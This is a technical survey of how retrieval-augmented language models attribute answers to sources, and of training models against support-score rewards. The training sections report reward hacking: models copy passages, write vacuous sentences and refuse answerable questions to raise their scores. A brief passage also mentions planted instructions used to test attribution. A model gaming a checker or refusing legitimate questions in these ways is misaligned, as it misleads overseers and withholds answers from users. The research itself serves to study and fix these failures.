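Comparing conditions shows how evidence changes a model's answers on average, but not where a particular sentence came from. Suppose a model answers 30 of 100 questions correctly with no evidence and 70 with retrieved evidence. The evidence turned at least 40 wrong answers into right ones, and could have turned as many as 70 if it also made all 30 originally right answers wrong. Comparing the answers question by question would give the exact number, but it wouldn't show which sentences in a long answer came from the passages rather than the model's memory.

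WebGPT's extracts supported 85% of the sentences that GPT-3.5 wrote with them, but they also supported 22% of the sentences it wrote without documents. Some of the supported sentences it wrote with the extracts could therefore have come from memory, and neither percentage identifies which ones.

Removing a passage and measuring the effect on one particular answer doesn't fully solve this problem. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, give the example of a passage from a software manual that correctly says a command works in an older version of a program. If the model already knows this, removing the passage may change nothing, so the passage gets a low influence score, just as an irrelevant one would. They tested four scoring methods on passages whose content the model either had or had not seen in training, and none could reliably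 tell the two kinds apart.

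## Deleting one document at a time

To find out which document mattered for a particular answer, researchers can delete the documents one at a time and measure how much less likely the same answer becomes. This is the leave-one-out score. For an answer *y* that a model wrote from a question *q* and a set of documents *C*, the calculation for document *d* has four steps:

1. Give the model the question and all the documents, and compute the log-probability of *y*. This is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to each token, given the tokens before it.
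2. Delete *d* and compute the log-probability of the same answer again.
3. Subtract the second figure from the first.
4. Divide by the number of tokens in the answer, so that long answers don't get higher scores just for being long.

$$\text{score}(d) = \frac{\log P(y \mid q, C) - \log P(y \mid q, C \text{ without } d)}{\text{number of tokens in } y}$$

Suppose a 10-token answer has a log-probability of -12 with all the documents and -20 without document A. The drop is 8, so A scores 0.8 per token. If the logarithms are natural, a score of 0.8 means A made each token about 2.2 times as likely on average. If deleting document B lowers the log-probability only to -13, B scores 0.1. If deleting document C raises it to -11.5, C scores -0.05, because including C made the answer slightly less likely.

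During this calculation, the model only assigns probabilities to an existing answer, which takes a single pass through the text and is much faster than writing a new one. Scoring 24 documents takes 25 passes, which can run at the same time.

A high score is evidence that the model used the document, but not that the document supports the answer. If the model misreads "closes at six" as "opens at six", the passage will probably still get a high score.

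Averaging over tokens can also hide a document's effect on an important fact. Suppose deleting a document lowers the log-probability of one name in a 100-token answer by 4 and leaves the log-probabilities of the other tokens unchanged. The document scores only 0.04, even if that name is all the reader wanted to know.

### Removing random subsets

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, introduced a related method that removes many random subsets of the context. It usually works with sentences instead of whole documents. Each sentence has a 50% chance of staying in, and the method computes the probability *p* of the original answer for each subset. It then fits a linear model:

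$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + w_1v_1 + w_2v_2 + \dots + w_nv_n$$

Here *v<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if sentence *i* stays in and 0 if it doesn't, and the weight *w<sub>i</sub>* is the sentence's score. The fitting procedure pushes most weights to zero, because only a few sentences usually affect a given statement. This keeps the number of subsets small. In one example, 32 subsets were enough for a context of 98 sentences, while leave-one-out would have needed 98 deletions. *AttriBoT* (2024) instead saves time by using a smaller model to approximate the leave-one-out scores.

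ContextCite can also score a single statement within an answer, but this can understate a source's influence when an earlier sentence already contains the same information. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old," deleting the source for his birth year may barely affect the second sentence, because the first already gives the year.

To evaluate ContextCite, Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the answer's log-probability fell. ContextCite generally did as well as or better than leave-one-out, and better than comparing the vectors of each source sentence and the generated statement. But Trinh and colleagues point out that such tests favour removal-based methods, because the tests also measure the effect of removing text.

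A more independent test used planted instructions designed to control the model's answer. Across three sets of attacks, ContextCite ranked the planted text first in 85% to 99% of cases. These were easy cases, because the model would have been very unlikely to write such answers without the planted text.

### Telling answer-bearing documents from distractors

*The Laws of Context Allocation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether leave-one-out scores identify the documents that contain an answer. Each set included two documents that each contained a different reference answer, and the rest were distractors. The questions came from ASQA and QAMPARI, two datasets whose questions often have several right answers.

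They reported the results as area under the curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen answer-bearing document scores higher than a randomly chosen distractor, with ties counting as half. A perfect measure has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Suppose the two answer-bearing documents score 0.8 and 0.3, and three distractors score 0.5, 0.1 and 0. The first answer-bearing document outscores all three distractors and the second outscores two, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

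Liu and colleagues compared deletion with two measures of relevance. BM25, a standard search formula, scores a document by the words it shares with the question, giving more weight to rare words. The other compares the question's vector with the document's.

| Distractors | Documents | BM25 | Question-document similarity | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From unrelated questions | 24 | near 1.0 | near 1.0 | 0.829 |
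| On the same question | 3 | 0.444 | 0.484 | 0.876 |

The two rows differ in both the number of documents and the type of distractor. The type made little difference for deletion. With 24 documents and distractors on the same question, deletion had an AUC of 0.824, almost the same as with unrelated distractors.

BM25 and vector similarity did well in the first test because documents about other subjects are easy to spot. They failed in the second because every document was relevant to the question, and neither measure takes the model's answer into account. The second test shows that a document's relevance to the question is a poor guide to whether it contains an answer.

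Liu and colleagues criticise lexical overlap in general, but this test doesn't show that unigram overlap fails, because it didn't measure how many words an answer shares with each document. Overlap might have done well, because the researchers chose distractors that did not contain a reference answer. The key words of a correct answer would therefore often occur only in the answer-bearing documents. A harder test would include documents that repeat the answer but that the model didn't use.

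They did try a measure that compares the vectors of the answer and each document. Deletion and vector similarity matched a language model's judgements of which documents supported the answers about equally well overall, though deletion was better at identifying the main source. They also used the scores in a system that writes several answers in turn and tries to draw on new documents each time. Deletion scores raised the share of reference answers found by 1.4 percentage points compared with assuming that the model used every document equally, while vector similarity brought no gain. These results modestly favour deletion over vector similarity, but don't show how deletion compares with measuring shared words.

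The AUC results are also limited because the researchers knew which documents contained an answer, but not which ones the model had used. If the model took an answer from memory, a perfect measure of use would give the document containing that answer a score of zero, and the test would count that as a mistake. An AUC of 0.876 therefore does not measure how accurately deletion detects use.

A separate analysis suggests that deletion and word-based scores can disagree. For 23,682 sets of answers, Liu and colleagues used deletion to estimate the share of supplied documents that the model had used. Among systems answering the same question, this share correlated at 0.10 with the share of reference answers found and at -0.17 with a word-based measure of grounding. The correlation can be negative because an answer copied from one document would have high word overlap but use only a small share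 of the documents.

### Documents that repeat each other

Deletion can miss a document's influence when another document contains the same information. Suppose documents A and B both say that the library opens at nine. The answer's log-probability is -12 if the model has at least one of them and -20 if it has neither. Deleting either one alone leaves the log-probability at -12, so both score zero even though the answer depends on the information they share.

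ContextCite partly avoids this problem because some of its random subsets leave out both documents. In the example, the log-probability is always -12 when A is present. When A is missing, B is present half the time, so the average is -16. The linear model therefore gives A and B a weight of about 4 each, half of the total drop of 8.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, also divide the credit. They average what each document contributes over every order in which the documents could be added. A contributes 8 if it is added before B and nothing if it is added after, so it again gets 4. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) uses them because documents that contribute equally get equal credit. But the exact calculation needs a score for every subset of the documents, and a set of 24 has almost 17 million subsets. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment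 in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that it is practical only for a few documents.

Repeated evidence is common. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, studied questions about long PDFs, in which a sentence often restates a number from a chart. For 19.5% of the questions in their main sample, a needed fact also appeared somewhere that the dataset's annotators had not marked. The team then took questions whose facts appeared more than once, hid either the marked location or every known copy, and asked the models again:

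| Model | Questions first answered correctly | Still correct, marked location hidden | Still correct, every known copy hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86.2% | 31.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 76.9% | 30.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 93.8% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 25 | 76.0% | 20.0% |

Hiding every copy of the fact shows that many of these answers depended on the document, while hiding only the marked location would suggest that most didn't. The samples are small, but the differences are large for all four models. Some answers stayed the same even in the broader test because the fact was still visible in a figure or logo.

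This matters for systems that check an answer by hiding the evidence the model cites, then withhold the answer if it doesn't change. Yuan and colleagues estimate that such a rule would withhold 86.2% of Qwen2.5-VL's correct answers in this test, assuming the model cited the marked location.

One remedy is to delete all the copies together, but a system must first find them. The team's automatic search found only about half of the pages with copies. Hiding the copies it found still closed 78% of the gap between hiding the marked location and hiding every known copy, probably because many of the missed pages weren't among the six that each model received. A simpler method, which hid every block of text containing the key words or numbers, made more answers fail. But it hid three times as much of the page and was more likely to change the results for questions whose facts appeared only once.

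Deleting the copies together can show that an answer depends on a fact in the documents. It can't show which copy the model used.

### Facts the model already knows

A model's memory can have the same effect as a second copy, as in the earlier example of the software manual. Trinh and colleagues showed this by training models on some of the documents the models would later be given. After training, scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and a third method based on removal fell, and the ranking of the documents changed considerably.

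In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested whether such scores can identify claims that come from memory. They changed a number or date throughout the retrieved passages and asked the question again. They counted a claim as coming from memory if the model gave the original value, and from the passages if it gave the new one. At first they forgot to change the passages' titles, where models could still read the original value, and this roughly doubled the apparent number of claims from memory.

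With the titles corrected, memory accounted for 1.2% to 15.7% of claims on ASQA, depending on the model. The researchers then measured how well several methods separated these claims from the rest:

| Method | AUC across six models |
|---|---|
| Deleting one passage at a time | 0.541 to 0.667 |
| Deleting all passages, scored over the sentence | 0.619 to 0.751 |
| Deleting all passages, scored at the number or date | 0.697 to 0.877 |

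ContextCite, tested on one model, scored 0.507, about the same as chance. Scoring only the number or date worked better because the other words in the sentence didn't dilute the result. In practice, though, the number or date to check isn't known in advance. Scoring every number in the answer instead lowered one model's AUC from 0.760 to 0.668.

Deleting one passage at a time did much worse here than in the tests by Liu and colleagues, where it scored 0.824 to 0.876. Both studies used questions from ASQA, but for different tasks. Deletion is fairly good at finding which documents in a set contain an answer, but poor at detecting whether the model took a claim from its documents or from memory.

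Even the best method in the table mostly detects whether the model could answer without the passages. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value without any passages for 220 claims, but it switched to the altered value for 191 of them. A small drop in probability therefore shows only that the model could have answered without the passage, and it may still have used it. The AUCs are also imprecise, because only 35 of this model's claims came from memory.

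### False positives and access to probabilities

Deciding whether a model used a document requires a cut-off score, which should depend on the number of documents. Liu and colleagues set negative scores to zero and rescale the others to add up to 1 for each answer. Under their rule for freely written answers, a document counts as used if its share is at least 20% in a set of five documents, or about 7% in a set of 24.

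To check for false positives, Liu and colleagues chose a cut-off that only 5% of unrelated distractors exceeded, then applied it to documents on the same question that contained no reference answer. When the model wrote its own answer for each set, up to 37% of these documents exceeded the cut-off. They call this an apparent rate because a document without the reference answer can still supply background or influence the wording, so the model may have used some of the flagged documents. When they kept the answer text the same for every set, the rate stayed close to the intended 5%. But real systems write their answers freely, so users can't easily tell which flagged documents are mistakes.

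The method also needs the probability of every token in the answer, with and without each document. Abbas and colleagues note that closed frontier models don't provide these figures. The largest model they tested had 14 billion parameters. With a closed model, researchers can instead delete the evidence, ask again and compare the written answers, as Yuan and colleagues did with GPT-6.1 Sol. This comparison misses changes in probability too small to alter the answer, and some answers change by chance. Even with identical inputs, GPT-6.1 Sol switched between right and wrong on 3% of the questions whose facts appeared only once.

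## Training models to score well on support

Developers also use support scores to train models. Small checkers use little enough compute to score every answer a model writes during training, and the training makes well-supported answers more likely. Pham and colleagues tried this on open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The largest, Qwen3.5-9B, reached a nearly perfect support score, mostly by copying from its passages and writing much less. Its answers also contained fewer of the right facts.

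### Copied, authored and vacuous sentences

The copy share of a sentence is the share of its words that lie inside long word-for-word matches with the passages:

$$\text{copy share} = \frac{\text{words inside matches of at least five words}}{\text{all words}}$$

A sentence is *copied* if its copy share is at least half, and *authored* otherwise. In the library example, "On weekdays the library opens at nine" has a copy share of 5/7, so it counts as copied. The false answer "The library opens at six on weekdays" has no five-word match, so it counts as authored even though all its words appear in the passage. An authored sentence is *vacuous* if the question alone supports it.

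Sentences copied from the source seldom lack support. In RAGTruth's human labels, which cover 131,087 sentences, 1.9% of copied sentences contained an error, compared with 12.2% of sentences the model wrote itself. The checker that Pham and colleagues used for training showed a gap in the same direction for every model and dataset they tested. The human labels matter because a checker might just score familiar wording more highly. Some of the gap may come from the subject matter, since a model has to write its own sentence when no passage states the point directly.

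### Why copying raises the score

Suppose a share ρ of an answer's sentences are copied, which leaves a share 1 - ρ that are authored. Let *s<sub>a</sub>* be the share of authored sentences that the passages support, and *s<sub>c</sub>* the share of copied ones. The support score *R* is the average of the two, weighted by how common each kind of sentence is:

$$R = (1-\rho)\,s_a + \rho\,s_c$$

Collecting the terms that contain ρ gives

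$$R = s_a + \rho(s_c - s_a)$$

If the support rate of copied sentences (*s<sub>c</sub>*) is higher than that of sentences the model writes itself (*s<sub>a</sub>*), the score rises with every sentence the model copies instead of writing. With *s<sub>a</sub>* = 0.80 and *s<sub>c</sub>* = 0.95, a model that copies 40% of its sentences scores 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.86. If it copies 70%, it scores 0.905, although its own sentences are no more reliable. To reach 0.905 while still copying 40%, it would have to raise the support rate of its own sentences from 0.80 to 0.875.

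The higher score is still accurate, because the share of unsupported sentences falls from 14% to 9.5%, which is good for the reader. But it does not mean that the model has become better at writing from evidence.

### What happened in training

Pham and colleagues used GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. For each of 3,689 questions, the model writes eight answers, and the checker scores each one. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

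They trained Qwen3.5-9B on the support score alone, and then with two penalties meant to prevent copying. The results on ASQA were:

| Training | Support | Copy share | Words | Vacuous | Declined | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Support score | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| With a penalty on drifting from the original model | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
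| With a penalty on copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

Exact match here is the share of ASQA's short reference answers that appear in the model's answer, and a 14-word answer can't contain many of them. After training on the support score alone, 81% of the model's answers contained no sentence it had written itself. The prompt had told the model to write in its own words, but the reward didn't depend on whether it did.

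Llama-3.1-8B's answers became even emptier. Its most frequent sentences were "A film was made." and "A song was released." It scored 99.8% on support but only 0.5% on exact match. It copied almost nothing, so a measure of copying would not have revealed the problem.

Training on pairs of answers had a similar but smaller effect. When Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to prefer the better-supported answer in each pair, its copy share rose to 53.4%. When the two answers in each pair had almost equal copy shares, the model's copy share still rose, to 44.9%.

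### Why the penalties failed

The penalty on drift, known as a KL penalty, grows as the model's predictions move away from those of the original model. It kept copying at its original level, but the answers became shorter and emptier, and refusals more than doubled. Pham and colleagues argue that changing the strength of the penalty would not help. In theory, the best model under a penalty of strength β gives each answer *y* a probability proportional to

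$$P_{\text{original}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

If two answers have support scores of 1.0 and 0.8, training to the optimum with the penalty strength used in the experiments (β = 0.04) would multiply the odds of the first answer over the second by *e*<sup>5</sup>, or about 148. With a penalty ten times stronger, the factor would be about 1.6. A stronger penalty reduces the model's shift towards high-scoring answers but does not eliminate it. The experiments did not test other strengths.

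The penalty on copying subtracted 0.071 times the answer's copy share from its support score. This figure was the gap in support between sentences the model copied and those it wrote itself, and was chosen so that copying would no longer raise the score. But the model could still score well by refusing to answer. The sentence "The provided passages do not contain the answer to this question." contains no copied text and makes no claim about the subject. The checker must have accepted most of these refusals as supported, because average support was 92.0% even though the model declined 64.5% of the questions.

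Across all four models and five datasets, 47.2% of the refusals under this penalty were wrong, because the passages answered the question at least in part. The two Llama models declined only about 7% of questions on average, but their answers became shorter. The side effect of a penalty therefore depends on the model, which makes it hard to predict.

A different approach is to reward detail directly. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) trains models to make true claims, whether or not any passage supports them. If an answer makes *T* claims and a checker finds *F* of them factual, the reward is

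$$\frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu B$$

where *B* is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than the original model's answer, and 0 otherwise. With λ = 0.1 and *B* the same for both, an answer with 13 factual claims out of 20 scores 0.11 more than one with two out of two, although a smaller share of its claims is factual. The log term makes each further claim worth less, which limits padding.

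Training with a reward of this kind doesn't always work. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports a shorter training run in which the share of factual claims rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 points on a second set of prompts, roughly a tenth of the published gains. The answers also became less detailed. A longer run might have done better.

### Giving credit only for authored sentences

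Pham and colleagues propose a method called Authored-Sentence Credit. A sentence earns credit only if it is authored, is not vacuous and has support in the passages. If *p* is the checker's probability that the passages support the sentence, the credit is

$$\max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}\right)$$

This is zero up to *p* = 0.5, about 0.58 at *p* = 0.75, and 1 at *p* = 1. A sentence that fails any of the three tests gets zero.

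The method also compares sentences instead of whole answers. Under ordinary GRPO, every sentence gets the advantage of the answer that contains it. Suppose the model writes two answers. The first has two supported sentences in its own words and one copied sentence, so its support score is 1. The second also has two supported sentences in its own words, but its third is unsupported, so it scores 2/3. If the checker is certain about each sentence, the advantages are:

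| Sentence | Ordinary GRPO | Authored-Sentence Credit |
|---|---|---|
| First answer: the two supported authored sentences | +1 | +0.71 |
| First answer: the copied sentence | +1 | -1.41 |
| Second answer: the two supported authored sentences | -1 | +0.71 |
| Second answer: the unsupported sentence | -1 | -1.41 |

Ordinary GRPO makes the copied sentence more likely and two good sentences less likely. In real samples, it hardly distinguished copying from good writing. Among the sentences whose probability it changed, it made more likely 72.0% of those that were copied, 75.5% of the supported, non-vacuous ones the model wrote itself, and 58.8% of the vacuous ones.

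The new method did better on all four models. These are averages over five datasets, three of which the researchers had kept out of training:

| Model | Authored sentences without support, before | After | Supported authored sentences per answer, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.7% | 2.9% | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 7.0% | 5.4% | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.9% | 10.9% | 1.1 | 1.6 |
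| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.9% | 16.1% | 0.9 | 1.6 |

Across the 20 combinations of model and dataset, the method cut the error rate of authored sentences by a median of 38% and increased supported authored sentences by a median of 46%. The models also copied less and declined less often. The comparison methods lowered the error rate almost as much, by 31% to 36%, but with them the models nearly always copied more, wrote less, wrote emptier sentences or declined more often.

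The size of the improvement is less certain than its direction. The error rates come from a language-model checker that rejects a sentence only when its confidence that the sentence lacks support is nearly 100%. On Qwen3.5-9B's ASQA answers before training, it rejected 5.1% of authored sentences, while a second checker rejected 17.7%. Human annotators, who didn't know which model had written each sentence, found 33.2% of Llama-3.1-8B's authored sentences on ELI5 unsupported before training and 24.8% after. This is a 25% reduction, compared with 38% under the first checker for the same model and dataset.

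### Limits of the remedy

The method did not make answers more correct. Exact match on ASQA stayed within one point of its original level for all four models, and two language models that compared whole answers rated the new ones about equal to the old. In a small human comparison, annotators preferred the new answer in 22 of 75 pairs and the old one in 12, a difference that could easily be chance. Supporting more of what a model writes still helps readers who want to check it.

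None of the three tests measures whether a sentence is relevant. One question in the study was what tax rate applies to lottery winnings in California. Before training, Qwen3.5-4B's answer began with the claim that the state does not tax lottery winnings, which was too broad because, according to the passage, California taxes winnings from other jurisdictions. After training with Authored-Sentence Credit, the model's answer was correct on this point from the start. Both answers gave the federal withholding rates, but the new one also included the fact that jackpots can be paid in 30 annual instalments, which is irrelevant to the tax rate.

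The trained models also answered questions they should have declined. Most of the original models' refusals were justified. When a trained model answered a question that the original had declined, the language model judging the two responses usually rated the refusal higher.

The copy test compares only the wording, so a model could change one word in every five and have a copied sentence counted as authored. Pham and colleagues checked for this and found fewer near-copies after training than before in 17 of the 20 combinations, so the models had not learned to evade the test this way in these experiments. Larger models, or models trained for longer, might learn to do so.

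The method also rewards answers that the passages support, whether or not the model used those passages. A fact recalled from memory gets full credit if a passage happens to contain it. The method gives no credit for a long word-for-word match, even though that is better evidence that the model used the passage.

### The case for copying more

Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, report that models that copied more from the retrieved documents made fewer unsupported statements on RAGTruth's 839 questions. They therefore train models to copy more.

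They use two measures of copying. If the copied fragments in an answer of *n* words have lengths *f<sub>1</sub>*, *f<sub>2</sub>* and so on, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\sum f_i}{n}, \qquad \text{density} = \frac{\sum f_i^2}{n}$$

A fragment can be a single word, so coverage is close to unigram overlap. Density rises with fragment length. A 10-word answer that copies a run of seven words and one separate word has a coverage of 0.8 and a density of 5. If the same eight words match only one at a time, coverage is still 0.8 but density falls to 0.8.

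To create training examples, Long and colleagues had a model write several answers to each question, some ordinary and others made up mostly of sentences copied from the context. They kept the answers that passed tests of support, copying, relevance and fluency, and trained smaller models to prefer the best of them. They needed only 365 questions, while a rival method used 18,000.

The trained version of Llama-3-8B scored 92.8% on FaithEval's false passages, where answers are marked correct if they agree with the passage. The best rival scored 80.2%. However, 241 of the 365 training questions came from FaithEval itself, though none of them were in the test. The results with accurate passages are therefore more reassuring, with average accuracy rising from 84.5% to 94.4% on two sets of questions that require several steps of reasoning.

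Copying explained only part of the gain in accuracy. Long and colleagues had also added the expected answer, where available, to the end of each preferred response, and wrong answers to the end of some rejected ones. When they left out this step, accuracy often fell nearly to that of the untrained model. Leaving out the high-copying answers also lowered accuracy.

The gains depended on how clearly the text stated the answer. On biomedical questions where experts had readily agreed on the answer, Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose from 75.5% to 86.9%. On questions where the experts had first disagreed, it rose only from 48.9% to 51.3%, and a related model got slightly worse. When the text only implies the answer, it may not contain a sentence that the model can copy to settle the question.

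Indiscriminate copying did badly even on Long and colleagues' own tests. One rival method reproduced long stretches of the context, with a coverage of 0.989 and a density of 50, but its responses contained the expected answer for only 17.9% of FaithEval questions. Long and colleagues' model had a coverage of 0.844 and a density of 10.5.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Pham and colleagues used a reward that measured only support, while Long and colleagues also selected for relevance and for the expected answer, which probably kept their model from relying on a few safe quotations. Neither study tested the other's training method on its own measures, so there is no direct evidence about which method produces better answers.

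### When a quotation is better than a paraphrase

Quotations are easier to check than paraphrases. *SEMQA* (2023) explains that a reader checking a paraphrase has to break it into statements, find the relevant parts of the source and compare the two. With an exact quotation, the reader mainly has to make sure that it isn't taken out of context. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* found that people took over 40% longer to check a sentence when a model had reworded the quotations in it.

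Rewording alone did not shorten the answers, which averaged 60 words when paraphrased and 57 when quoted. They became much shorter, at 33 words, only when the model could also drop details and draw conclusions. For example, for a question about whether the directors of two films came from the same country, the quoted answer contained four statements about the films and their directors but not the word "No", which came first in the condensed answer.

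The study recommends quotation when mistakes would have serious consequences and the sources contain what the reader needs in a suitable form, as when a lawyer searches legal documents or a researcher looks for relevant papers. Paraphrase is better when the reader can't use the original wording, as when a patient wants to understand a medical record. That is also the hardest case, because a mistake in the paraphrase could harm the patient, who may be unable to spot it.

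A model's explanation is a poor substitute for the source text. In a user study of a tool that extracts data from documents, *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that a language model's explanations let people check answers quickly but made them less likely to notice errors.

Some systems now answer only in quotations. *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) describes one that searches about 114,000 research papers on language processing and returns exact extracts. Such a system can still choose the wrong sentence, though it can't invent one. On 100 pairs of a query and a section of a paper, the words selected by the best model had an F1 of 53.6% against those marked by human annotators. The annotators also found the task difficult, and sometimes had to work through a technical section to tell whether it was relevant.

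An exact quotation can also mislead. When asked about the right to property under India's constitution, a system in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* quoted a web page as saying that it is a legal right but not a fundamental one. On the page, this was one of the statements in a multiple-choice question that asked which were correct.
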